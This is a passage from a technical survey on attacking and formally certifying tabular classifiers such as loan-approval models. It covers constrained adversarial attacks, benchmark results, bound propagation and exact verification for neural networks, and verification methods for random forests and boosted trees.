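The instalment formula is now part of φ, which also handles rounding and the lender's pricing, so the formula need not be stated as a constraint. A change to the loan amount counts as one change. The certificate does not depend on what the applicant knows about the derived columns. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) tests ten threat models that differ in the attacker's access to the model, the data and the rules. A certificate over R(z) holds in all ten, provided that the attacker's changes stay within R(z).

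The proof must now cover the pipeline as well as the model. A simple method computes a range for each derived column. If the loan lies between 11,000 and 12,000 and income between 3,000 and 3,300, the instalment lies between 365.36 and 398.57 and the ratio between 0.111 and 0.133. A proof over all combinations of values in these ranges is sound, but it again includes impossible rows, such as the corner that scored 0.771 above.

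Splitting the raw range reduces the problem. For loans from 11,000 to 11,500, the instalment is at most 381.96, so the lowest score in the box is 0.827. For loans from 11,500 to 12,000, the lowest score is 0.821. Both are above 0.8, so the two small boxes together certify an approval that one large box could not. Splitting increases running time, because halving the range of each of ten raw columns produces 1,024 boxes.

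For malware, the raw input is a working program, and the pipeline extracts thousands of columns from it. Altering programs and checking that they still run is much slower than altering rows, so researchers often alter the model's columns directly and add constraints. This is a reasonable way to test a model, but the value of a certificate obtained this way depends on how accurately the constraints describe the changes that are possible in a working program.

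### Results of tests that respect the rules

Attacks that respect the rules need a measure of how badly a row breaks them. Simonetto and colleagues turn each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies it. If a loan of 11,000 should have an instalment of 365.36 but the row lists 398.57, the penalty is 33.21 before rescaling. The attack subtracts the penalties from the quantity it maximises, and a repair step recalculates columns that follow from others, which here resets the instalment to 365.36. Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, first runs this fast gradient method and then applies the slower genetic search to the rows where that fails.

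In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues used CAA on more than 200 neural networks and compared it with attacks that ignore the rules. The rules for the credit data are mostly non-linear, those for intensive-care patients are linear, and those for phishing are half linear and half if-then. The table shows results for networks with ordinary training when the attacker could move each row by an L2 distance of up to 0.5 in rescaled units. RLN, STG and TabNet are neural network designs for tabular data. Accuracy is measured only on the class the attacker wants to escape, such as rejected loans or phishing sites.

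| Data and network | No attack | Attack ignoring the rules | Attack respecting the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 73.1% | 5.3% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The attack that ignores the rules appears harmless on the credit data because invalid rows count as failed attacks here. Its results are therefore no help in telling the RLN network, which valid attacks defeat every time, from the STG network, which withstands most of them. Across the networks with ordinary training, the correlation between accuracy under unconstrained attacks and accuracy under valid ones was only 0.15 for credit, though it was 0.62 for intensive care. A model chosen for its resistance to unconstrained attacks may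 therefore be vulnerable to valid ones.

An attack test that respects the rules can still be inconclusive. On the botnet data, an RLN network kept 94.0% accuracy when the genetic search ran for 100 rounds. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Two other designs, STG and TabTransformer, withstood the search throughout. They may be robust, or a better search might defeat them, and a certificate would settle the question. The same doubt applies to the malware networks in *TabularBench*, which kept at least 92% accuracy on data with far more columns.

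Adversarial training, which adds attacked rows to the training data, often helps. In the 2023 experiments on credit data, it raised accuracy under CAA from 0.1% to 66.1% for an RLN network, but only from 6.6% to 14.7% for VIME. The attacked rows used in training did not obey the rules, and Simonetto and colleagues conclude that such rows, which take less computation to produce, are sufficient. This is plausible because a model that resists every change in B(x) also resists the valid ones, which is also why a certificate over B(x) is sound. However, the small gain for VIME shows that this training does not always work.

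The 2021 study also tested a defence that adds engineered constraints, chosen to be hard for an attack to satisfy, and found it as effective as adversarial training. This result may partly reflect the limits of the search algorithms, because if the lender computes the extra columns from the form, every applicant satisfies the new constraints automatically.

Tabular foundation models, which lead accuracy rankings, do badly in these tests. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applied CAA to two of them on the credit data. Accuracy fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for an STG network. The foundation models classify a new row by comparing it with labelled example rows supplied with it. Gradually replacing those examples with attacked versions, without retraining, raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An STG network with adversarial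 training reached 81.5%.

High figures of this kind need checking against the other class, since they leave out the honest applicants. One STG network in *TabularBench*, trained on attacked and synthetic rows, was 81.2% accurate under attack on the credit data but only 50.5% accurate overall. Its published precision and recall imply that it would reject about 58% of the borrowers who repaid, compared with about 36% for the ordinary STG network. A TabNet network for botnet traffic scored 100% under attack by flagging almost everything, but its overall accuracy was 1.6%.

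AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues (2026), gives unrealistic rows less weight instead of discarding them. A row keeps its full weight up to a threshold distance, which is the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical columns plus 2 for each categorical column. At twice the threshold, the weight falls to a tenth. Constrained versions of the attacks also round whole-number columns and make exactly one category active. This catches errors in types and encodings, but the three conditions that mark a row as invalid all concern categories, so an application whose instalment does not match its amount could still count in full. The median is also a questionable measure of plausible change, because it describes a typical value and gives little information about how far that value can move.

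### Constraints learned from data

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, and 14 of the studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues used handwritten rules. Such rules are not always reported consistently. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues described the 360 botnet rules as 326 linear and 34 non-linear, while *TabularBench* describes all 360 as linear. For the credit data, *TabularBench* gives 9 rules in one place and 10 in another. These discrepancies hardly affect an attack test, but a certificate needs an exact list of the rules.

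The simplest alternative is to learn ranges from the data. In *TabularBench*, the limits for each credit column are the smallest and largest values in the training set. If the lender with 1,000 past applicants and a highest income of 10,500 did the same, an applicant who earns 12,000 would count as impossible. If new applicants resemble past ones, the chance that the next one falls outside a given limit is about 1 in 1,001. With 28 numerical columns there are 56 limits, so up to 5.6% of ordinary applicants could fall outside at least one. With the 915,000 training rows in the real dataset, the figure is below 0.01%. This calculation does not apply to attackers, who can choose extreme values.

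Mathov and colleagues treat a row as valid, or "consistent", if its probability given its true class exceeds a threshold ε. This excludes impossible rows, such as a person who died before being born, but also combinations that are merely rare. Excluding rare rows makes sense for an attack that aims to be inconspicuous. A certificate that excluded them would not cover cases where the model has seen little data, and an attacker could look for rows there.

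Other methods search the data for denial constraints, which are rules that a certain combination of values never occurs, such as more open accounts than total accounts. The *CaFA* attack mines these constraints automatically and moves each altered row to a nearby one that satisfies them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used *CaFA* on census, phishing and bank-marketing data to compare a neural network with kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to training rows. From its image and tabular experiments together, the paper concludes that kernel machines are more robust than ordinary neural networks. A falsely mined rule would distort such a comparison less than it would distort a certificate, because all the models face the same attack. The study of tabular foundation models could not use *CaFA* because its datasets had too many constraints for the mining software.

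Generative models, which learn to produce new rows similar to the training data, are an even less reliable source of rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of generated rows violated known constraints.

A lender can ensure that a learned rule holds by checking every application against it. *TabularBench* describes systems that quarantine any input that breaks a rule and return a rejection. If such a check runs before the model, an attacker cannot get automatic approval for a row that breaks the rule, and a certificate can safely rely on the rule for every row that reaches the model. The lender could send applications that break the rule to staff instead of rejecting them. For the lender with 1,000 past applicants, this would mean manually reviewing up to 5.6% of ordinary applications.

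## Verifying neural networks when some inputs are categories

Once a lender has decided which rows can occur, it needs a way to prove that the model classifies them all the same way. For neural networks, most methods compute bounds on the output over this perturbation set. If a positive score means approval, a lower bound above zero certifies the approval.

### Bounds on a tiny network

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose such a network has two inputs, a and b, which are rescaled changes in a loan's amount and term, each between −1 and 1.

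z_1 = a + b and z_2 = a − b

h_1 = max(0, z_1) and h_2 = max(0, z_2)

score = 2.5 − h_1 − h_2

The unchanged application has a = b = 0 and scores 2.5. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each quantity in turn. Both z_1 and z_2 lie between −2 and 2, so h_1 and h_2 lie between 0 and 2, and the score is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to certify the approval. The bound is loose because h_1 and h_2 can't both equal 2 at once, since h_1 needs b = 1 to get there and h_2 needs b = −1.

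Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then max(0, z) is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that line is 0.5z + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

h_1 + h_2 ≤ 0.5(a + b) + 1 + 0.5(a − b) + 1 = a + 2.

The b terms cancel, so the sum is at most 3 and the score is at least −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the approval is safe, but neither method can prove it. If the constant were 3.5 instead of 2.5, linear bounds would certify the approval, but interval bounds would still fail.

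The looseness builds up from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network's output lies between −33 and 18.89, but interval propagation gives −56 to 32. Using these bounds during training can reduce the problem. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) does this for image classifiers, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports much tighter bounds for text classifiers trained this way. A lender that already has a network would have to retrain it.

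### Exact verification

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly by adding a switch s, which is either 0 or 1. For the first neuron, the conditions are

h_1 ≥ 0, h_1 ≥ z_1, h_1 ≤ 2s, h_1 ≤ z_1 + 2(1 − s).

These conditions force h_1 = z_1 when s = 1 and h_1 = 0 when s = 0. A solver that minimises the score under them finds the true minimum of 0.5. The 2s in the conditions come from the interval bounds, so tighter bounds also help the exact solver.

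Branch and bound splits the problem into cases until cheap bounds settle each one. The tiny network needs three cases:

- If z_1 ≤ 0, then h_1 = 0 and h_2 is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If z_1 ≥ 0 and z_2 ≤ 0, then h_2 = 0 and h_1 is at most 2, so the score is again at least 0.5.
- If both are at least 0, then h_1 + h_2 = 2a, which is at most 2, and the score is at least 0.5.

The approval is now certified. A verifier can also split the input ranges, for example by treating negative and positive values of the input *a* separately. At worst, the number of cases doubles with each neuron that can be either on or off.

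### Hard in theory, often feasible in practice

Complete verification is hard in the worst case (coNP-hard) even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, as *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves. Having few inputs only partly helps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer, checking every region takes time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each extra input multiplies this estimate by 100, and one-hot encoding a column with ten categories adds ten inputs.

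These results concern the worst case. The proof by Froese and colleagues constructs networks that encode a hard graph problem, and a network trained on loan data might not resemble them. The theory rules out a general guarantee about running time, but a particular network may still be easy to verify.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives a better idea of what is feasible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million, and from one input to 1.2 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. A deliberately simple entry, which used linear bounds without branching, proved only 544.

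Running time is still an obstacle. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. On their full test sets, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems unresolved with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Widening one of the networks raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. The share of unresolved problems rose from 6.58% to 14.33%, enough to account for the whole drop in certified accuracy.

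Neither the 2026 report nor its predecessor, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), describes a benchmark on credit, fraud or any other table that mixes numbers and categories. The closest benchmarks use networks that estimate the size of database queries, with up to 308 inputs, and networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 sensor values. A loan network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons would have about 10,700 parameters, slightly fewer than the competition's aircraft-collision networks, which verifiers handle well. But the aircraft-collision networks have only five inputs, all numerical, so those results provide little evidence about tables.

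### What one-hot columns do to the bounds

Suppose employment has three categories and a first-layer neuron gives their columns weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. Interval propagation lets each column vary between 0 and 1 independently, so it allows a sum of 0.9 for an applicant whose job is both permanent and temporary, although no single category gives more than 0.5. The error grows with the number of categories. If a feature has 100 categories, 50 with a weight of 0.1 and the rest with a weight of zero, the interval bound is 5 but the true maximum is 0.1.

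The verifier can fix this by calculating the sum for each category and taking the largest and smallest results, here 0.5 and −0.2. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) does this for text by passing every possible substitution through the first layer. In a table with several categorical columns, the verifier adds the maximums for each column to get the upper bound and the minimums to get the lower bound, then adds the range contributed by the numerical columns. If the columns can change independently, this gives the exact range of every weighted sum in the first layer.

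A limit on the number of changes needs more care. Suppose that changing each of three columns could raise a neuron's sum by at most 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Two changes can then raise it by at most 0.8. Huang and colleagues multiply the largest single effect by the number of changes allowed, which gives 1.0. This bound is sound but looser than the sum of the two largest effects. A lender also can't certify each column separately and combine the results, because two features can each be irrelevant alone yet change the decision together (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026, *FAME*).

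The bounds become somewhat loose again in the second layer. Suppose another neuron has weights of −0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same three categories, and the next layer adds the two neurons' outputs. Each neuron can reach 0.5, but for different categories, so adding their separate maximums gives 1.0, which no single category can produce. The true maximum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, from the middle category.

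| Method | Upper bound on the sum of the two outputs |
|---|---|
| Each one-hot column varies independently | 1.8 |
| Maximum over categories for each neuron | 1.0 |
| Linear bounds, with the maximum over categories taken at the end | 0.86 |
| True maximum | 0.8 |

The linear method does better because it expresses both neurons in terms of the same category before taking the maximum. Interval propagation records only that each output lies between 0 and 0.5, and loses the fact that no single applicant can produce both maxima.

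An exact solver avoids the problem if it treats the one-hot columns as whole numbers that sum to 1. If it only requires them to lie between 0 and 1, it may return a counterexample that is half permanent and half temporary. Tools that accept only ranges need a workaround. In one of the competition's synthetic benchmarks, extra neurons produce a positive output whenever an input is not 0 or 1, and the problem statement excludes positive values of that output. The neurons could compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), for example, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The extra neurons add cases to the search.

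Other verification methods have needed similar changes. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) extends a box-based analysis with the rule that exactly one category is active. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) writes this rule as an explicit constraint, but its robustness property fixes all categories and lets only the numbers vary. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) observes that one-hot encoding gives the input space more dimensions than there are variables. A verifier that splits input ranges should therefore branch on the category itself, because splitting a one-hot column halfway does not correspond to a real choice of category.

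### Checking every combination

With categories, the model can also be run on every permitted combination. With m columns of K values each, the number of inputs that differ from the original in exactly k columns is the number of ways to choose k of the m columns, multiplied by (K − 1)^k. For eight columns of ten values each, the totals are as follows.

| Columns changed, at most | Inputs to check |
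|---|---|
| 1 | 73 |
| 2 | 2,341 |
| 3 | 43,165 |
| 4 | 502,435 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 |

At 100,000 rows a second, checking two changes takes about 0.02 seconds, four take 5 seconds and all eight take 17 minutes. This method is sound and complete, works for any type of model, and can skip combinations that break a business rule. A lender hardly needs anything more sophisticated to check a few changes to columns with few categories. The method is much less practical for two columns with 10,000 merchants each, because changing both allows almost 100 million combinations.

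Text reaches this many combinations sooner. In an example by Huang and colleagues, up to three typing errors in a seven-word sentence produce 2,951 variants, even when each letter can only be replaced by an adjacent one on the keyboard. Their bounds cover all the variants in two passes through the network, but the method is incomplete, so it can fail to verify a prediction that is robust.

A verifier can enumerate the combinations of categories and, for each one, bound the network's output over the numerical ranges, which contain too many values to list. If an exact verifier needs one second per combination, allowing two category changes means 39 minutes of checking per application, and allowing four means almost six days. Fast bounds can settle the easy combinations first, leaving fewer for the exact verifier.

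### Which business rules these tools can use

Linear rules are easy to combine with the bounds, which are also linear. The requirement that one-hot columns sum to 1 and a limit on the number of category changes are both linear. For each categorical column, 1 minus the value in the original category's position is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. Adding these terms gives the number of changes.

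*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast way to use linear constraints within branch and bound. For a box with n inputs and one linear constraint, its complete method finds the exact minimum of a linear function in time proportional to n log n. A second method needs less computation and uses the constraint only to shrink the box.

The loan model from the previous section, 1 + loan/10,000 − instalment/300, shows the difference. Over loans from 11,000 to 12,000 and instalments from 365.36 to 398.57, its lowest score was 0.771, below the approval threshold of 0.8. With the rate and term fixed, a linear rule limits the instalment to at most 0.033214 times the loan. Shrinking the box does not help, because every loan amount and every instalment in the two ranges still occurs in some permitted row. The complete method raises the minimum to 0.871 and certifies the approval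 without splitting. With several constraints, it improves the bound one constraint at a time, so the result is still sound but may not be exact.

In tests on a benchmark for the stability of control systems, the complete method cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, and the time from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks for database and video systems, it halved the number of cases, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds because each case took more work. The constraints in these tests came from the search itself. Zhou and colleagues say the method can also take constraints from other sources, which would include business rules, but they did not test it on tabular data.

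Products and ratios need straight-line approximations, as ReLUs do. For an instalment of 398.57, the ratio of instalment to income falls along a curve as income rises. Between incomes of 3,000 and 3,300, a straight line joining the ends of the curve is at most about 0.0003 too high. A line joining the ends between 1,000 and 10,000 gives 0.219 at an income of 5,500, where the true ratio is 0.072. Splitting the income range brings the line closer to the curve but creates more cases. If-then rules also require splitting, with one case for each way of satisfying the rule.

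Until 2026, the competition's standard language for specifying such rules could not express linear relations between inputs. Its new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows these and non-linear operations, although the tools do not yet support all of it. One power-grid benchmark avoided the old limits by adding layers to the network that calculate the non-linear quantities. A lender could do the same with the instalment and the ratio, so that the verifier works directly on the form, though it would still have to approximate the formulas.

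### Tabular transformers and in-context models

No certificate appears to have been published for a tabular transformer or for an in-context model such as TabPFN, which works from labelled examples. Studies of these models test robustness empirically. For example, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses attacks, and *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) measures resistance to noise.

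The difficulty probably comes from size and structure. Transformers use attention, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a verifier has to approximate products as well as ReLUs. The team that proposed the vision transformers in VNN-COMP deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Even so, in one vision-transformer benchmark, Zhou and colleagues proved only 61% of the problems for which attacks had found no counterexamples.

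For an in-context model, the labelled examples are also part of the input. If an adversary can alter only the application, a certificate can treat the examples as constants, but it no longer applies once the lender replaces them. An adversary who can alter the examples has far more values to change, up to 5 million in TabPFN v2, which accepts up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Enumeration still works for changes to the application's categories, because the model can classify the 2,341 variants within two changes as additional rows.

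### Proofs about the network that actually runs

Verifiers usually prove properties of an idealised network that calculates with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, whose limited precision means that the order of operations can affect the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1. In standard double precision, rounding down, the result is 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it adds it last. Single precision has the same problem from 2^24, or 16,777,216. If a lender stores amounts in cents in single precision, a loan of 167,772.17 becomes 167,772.16.

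Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the numerical precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. This attack requires tampering with the network, so it matters most to a lender that buys its model from a supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when the score is close to the threshold. Requiring a lower bound somewhat above zero gives some protection, but it is a proof only if the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error.

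The 2026 competition changed its rules for a related reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the input constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Counterexamples must now satisfy the input constraints exactly, though outputs may still miss by up to 0.0001 without a penalty. Under such a rule, a lender has to write the tolerance the instalment formula needs into the constraint itself.

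Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Where enumeration is feasible, a lender can avoid many of these problems by running the production system on every variant. If the system always performs its calculations in the same order, applicants would receive the same answers as in the check.

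## Verifying random forests and boosted trees

Checking every combination works for categories because there are only finitely many of them. A tree-based model also reduces each numeric column to finitely many cases, because it compares the column only with fixed thresholds. If a model tests income only against 2,500 and 4,000, all possible incomes fall into three intervals, and the model gives the same prediction for an income of 3,000 as for 3,900 if the other columns stay the same.

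Random forests and boosted trees remain common in healthcare and finance, according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* that boosted trees don't need rescaled columns. A lender can therefore state the threat model in the data's original units, such as months or amounts of money.

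### One tree

Suppose a single tree decides on loans using income and loan amount. The applicant from the earlier examples earns 3,000 and asks for 12,000, so they reach the second leaf.

| Leaf | Decision | Smallest change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Income below 2,500 | Reject | Income falls by just over 500 |
| Income at least 2,500, loan below 15,000 | Approve | None |
| Income from 2,500 to 4,000, loan at least 15,000 | Reject | Loan rises by 3,000 |
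| Income at least 4,000, loan at least 15,000 | Approve | Income rises by 1,000 and loan by 3,000 |

The certified radius is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different decision. If incomes span 10,000 and loans span 30,000, the two rejecting leaves are 0.05 and 0.1 away after min-max scaling, so the exact L-infinity radius is 0.05. Under a threat model in which applicants never understate their income, the first leaf is unreachable and the radius doubles to 0.1.

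*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this check takes time proportional to the number of leaves. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to L0, L2 and similar distances. The nearest point of a box can be found one column at a time. A value already inside the box's range for that column stays the same, and any other value moves to the nearest edge. The same argument applies to costs that add up across columns.

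Business rules add little difficulty here. The verifier can ignore any leaf that no possible row reaches, such as one for an applicant who is both permanently employed and self-employed. If the rules are linear, it can find the nearest possible row in each of the remaining leaves by solving one small optimisation problem per leaf.

### Why many trees are hard

A single tree is rarely accurate enough, and combining trees multiplies the number of leaf combinations to check. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, give the example of ten trees with 64 leaves each, which have 64^10, or about 10^18, combinations. Many of these can't occur because their tests contradict each other. If one tree's leaf requires an income below 2,500 and another's requires one above 4,000, no applicant reaches both. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings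 of Tree Ensembles* (2019) enumerates only the combinations that can occur, which is practical only if few enough remain.

No exact method is likely to verify every tree ensemble quickly. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into trees. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "a or not b or c". Each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 if the clause is satisfied and minus the number of clauses if it isn't. With 13 clauses, the trees add up to 13 if every clause is satisfied and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any isn't. A method that was fast for all tree ensembles would therefore solve every 3-SAT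 problem quickly, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

### Compatible leaves as cliques

Chen and colleagues turn verification into a graph problem. Each leaf that the perturbation set can reach becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another. With K trees, a clique of K points contains one leaf from each tree, and the model's score for those leaves is the sum of their values.

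The method works because if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group has a point in common. In a single column, each box is an interval. If every pair of intervals overlaps, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, so the values between them belong to every interval. Taking one such value from each column gives a point that lies in every box. A verifier therefore only has to compare leaves in pairs.

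With at most n leaves per tree and d columns, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes time of at most

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term counts every way of choosing one leaf per tree. The second reflects the limited number of ways that boxes in a few dimensions can overlap. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes eight leaves per tree.

| Trees (K) | Columns (d) | n^K | (2Kn)^d |
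|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 512 | 2,304 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 × 10^90 | 2,560,000 |
| 10 | 28 | 1 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^61 |
| 100 | 28 | 2 × 10^90 | 5 × 10^89 |

Verification can be manageable for a model with many trees or many columns, but the bound is useless when the model has both. But the bound is a worst case, and the threat model can reduce it considerably. Columns that can't change don't count toward d, because every remaining leaf already agrees with their fixed values. If an applicant can alter only two of 28 columns, the second row of the table applies instead of the last.

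With so few changeable columns, a lender hardly needs the graph. A hundred trees with eight leaves each contain 700 tests. Even if all of them were on the two changeable columns, 350 on each, they would divide the possible values into at most 351 × 351 = 123,201 cells. The lender could run the model once in each cell, which would take about 1.2 seconds at 100,000 rows a second.

### Bounds that improve with time

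For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute only a bound. Suppose a lender approves applications with a positive score, incomes can range from 2,700 to 3,300, and the model has two trees.

- The first returns −1 if income is below 2,800 and 2 otherwise.
- The second returns 2 if income is below 3,200 and −1 otherwise.

An applicant earning 3,000 scores 4. Adding the lowest leaf score from each tree gives a lower bound of −2, which is too low to certify the approval. But no income can reach both of those leaves, because one requires an income below 2,800 and the other requires at least 3,200. Merging the two trees into one gives three income intervals with scores of 1, 4 and 1, so the approval holds at every income.

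The method merges trees in small groups, adds up the worst result from each group to get a bound, and then merges the groups if time allows. The bound is sound after every round and exact once all the trees have been merged. Merging in pairs takes at most eight rounds for 200 trees, but each round can be exponentially harder than the one before, so the method often stalls after a few.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, a tool that takes much smaller steps. It builds combinations one leaf at a time and estimates the worst score each partial combination could lead to by adding the values of the leaves already chosen to the lowest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. It then extends the partial combination with the lowest estimate. In the example, the estimate starts at −2. Choosing either leaf of the first tree raises it to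 1, which already certifies the approval.

The lowest estimate is always a valid bound, so a user can stop the search at any time. A variant that gives the estimates less weight reaches complete combinations sooner. Each complete combination corresponds to an actual row, and any such row that the model rejects disproves robustness. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas finds exact answers more often than the merging method, gives tighter bounds when it doesn't, and can be orders of magnitude faster.

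### Trees as a mixed-integer program

The mixed-integer programs of the previous section can also represent trees, and here they need no bounds on intermediate values. Kantchelian and colleagues use one switch for each distinct test and one variable for each leaf. For the single tree above, let p_1, p_2 and q equal 1 when income is below 2,500, income is below 4,000 and the loan is below 15,000. Number the leaves from 1 to 4 in the order of the table. The conditions are

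p_1 ≤ p_2

l_1 = p_1 = 1 − (l_2 + l_3 + l_4)

l_2 ≤ q ≤ 1 − (l_3 + l_4)

l_3 ≤ p_2 ≤ 1 − l_4.

The first condition ensures that an income below 2,500 also counts as below 4,000. The others make exactly one leaf variable equal to 1, the one for the leaf that the tests lead to. In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but trees with the same test share a switch. Another condition requires the leaf values to add up to the opposite decision.

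The solver then looks for the cheapest change that satisfies all this. If each unit of income or loan costs the applicant 1 to change, the cost is

500p_1 + 1,000(1 − p_2) + 3,000(1 − q).

Setting the three weights to 1 gives the L0 distance, and the formulation also covers L2 and L-infinity, so it suits the cost budgets that tabular data often needs. Categorical features are easy to add as constraints. With four employment types, for example, exactly three of the four tests of the form "this one-hot column is below 0.5" must be true.

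The program is no larger than the model, but it can take very long to solve. Kantchelian and colleagues trained 1,000 boosted trees to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, adding training images with up to 28 pixels altered. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver had not finished on the resulting model. The added images had made the model harder to evade in L0 distance but easier in L1 (the sum of the changes), L2 and L-infinity distance, so it matters that a lender trains against the threat model it wants to certify.

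Other tools translate the trees into a logical formula and use a solver to check whether any row satisfies the formula and gets a different decision. Einziger and colleagues' tool treats whole-number columns separately. For an applicant aged 40 and a radius of 1.5 years, it considers only ages 39, 40 and 41.

### When one-split trees are easy

A decision stump is a tree with a single test, so a sum of stumps is a sum of separate functions, one for each column. This makes some threat models easy to check. In an L-infinity ball or a box, each column can reach its worst value regardless of the others, so the verifier finds each column's worst contribution to the score and adds these up. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute exact robustness. For an L0 limit of k columns, Wang and colleagues find how far each column could lower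 the score and add the k largest drops.

L1 and L2 distances are harder because the columns share one allowance. Suppose an application scores 9, approval requires a positive score, and an attacker has an allowance of 10 units. One change uses 6 units and lowers the score by 7, and two others use 5 units each and lower it by 5 each. The first change lowers the score most per unit, but it leaves too little for either of the others, so the score only falls to 2. Making the other two changes instead lowers it to −1. Finding the best selection is the knapsack problem, and Wang and colleagues prove that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for every such distance.

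| Model | L0 | L-infinity | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Many stumps | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Many deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The case in the middle row is easier in practice than it looks. If all costs are whole numbers and the budget is 1,000, a program can go through the columns one by one and record the lowest score the attacker can achieve at each total cost from 0 to 1,000. There are only 1,001 totals to consider, and the answer is exact. For other costs, Wang and colleagues round in the attacker's favour, which keeps the certificate sound but makes it slightly loose.

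The larger drawback is that stumps can't combine columns. They can't learn that a large loan is risky only for people with low incomes, unless the table has a column such as the instalment-to-income ratio. Other restrictions on trees can also make checking fast. Stumps also work well with certificates based on random noise.

### Relations between columns break the shortcut

Comparing leaves in pairs is enough for boxes, but not once rules connect the columns. Suppose that employment has only three categories, with one-hot columns x1, x2 and x3, and that three trees have leaves for "not permanent" (x1 ≤ 0), "not temporary" (x2 ≤ 0) and "not self-employed" (x3 ≤ 0). As boxes, they share points such as (0, 0, 0). The one-hot rule adds the plane

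x1 + x2 + x3 = 1.

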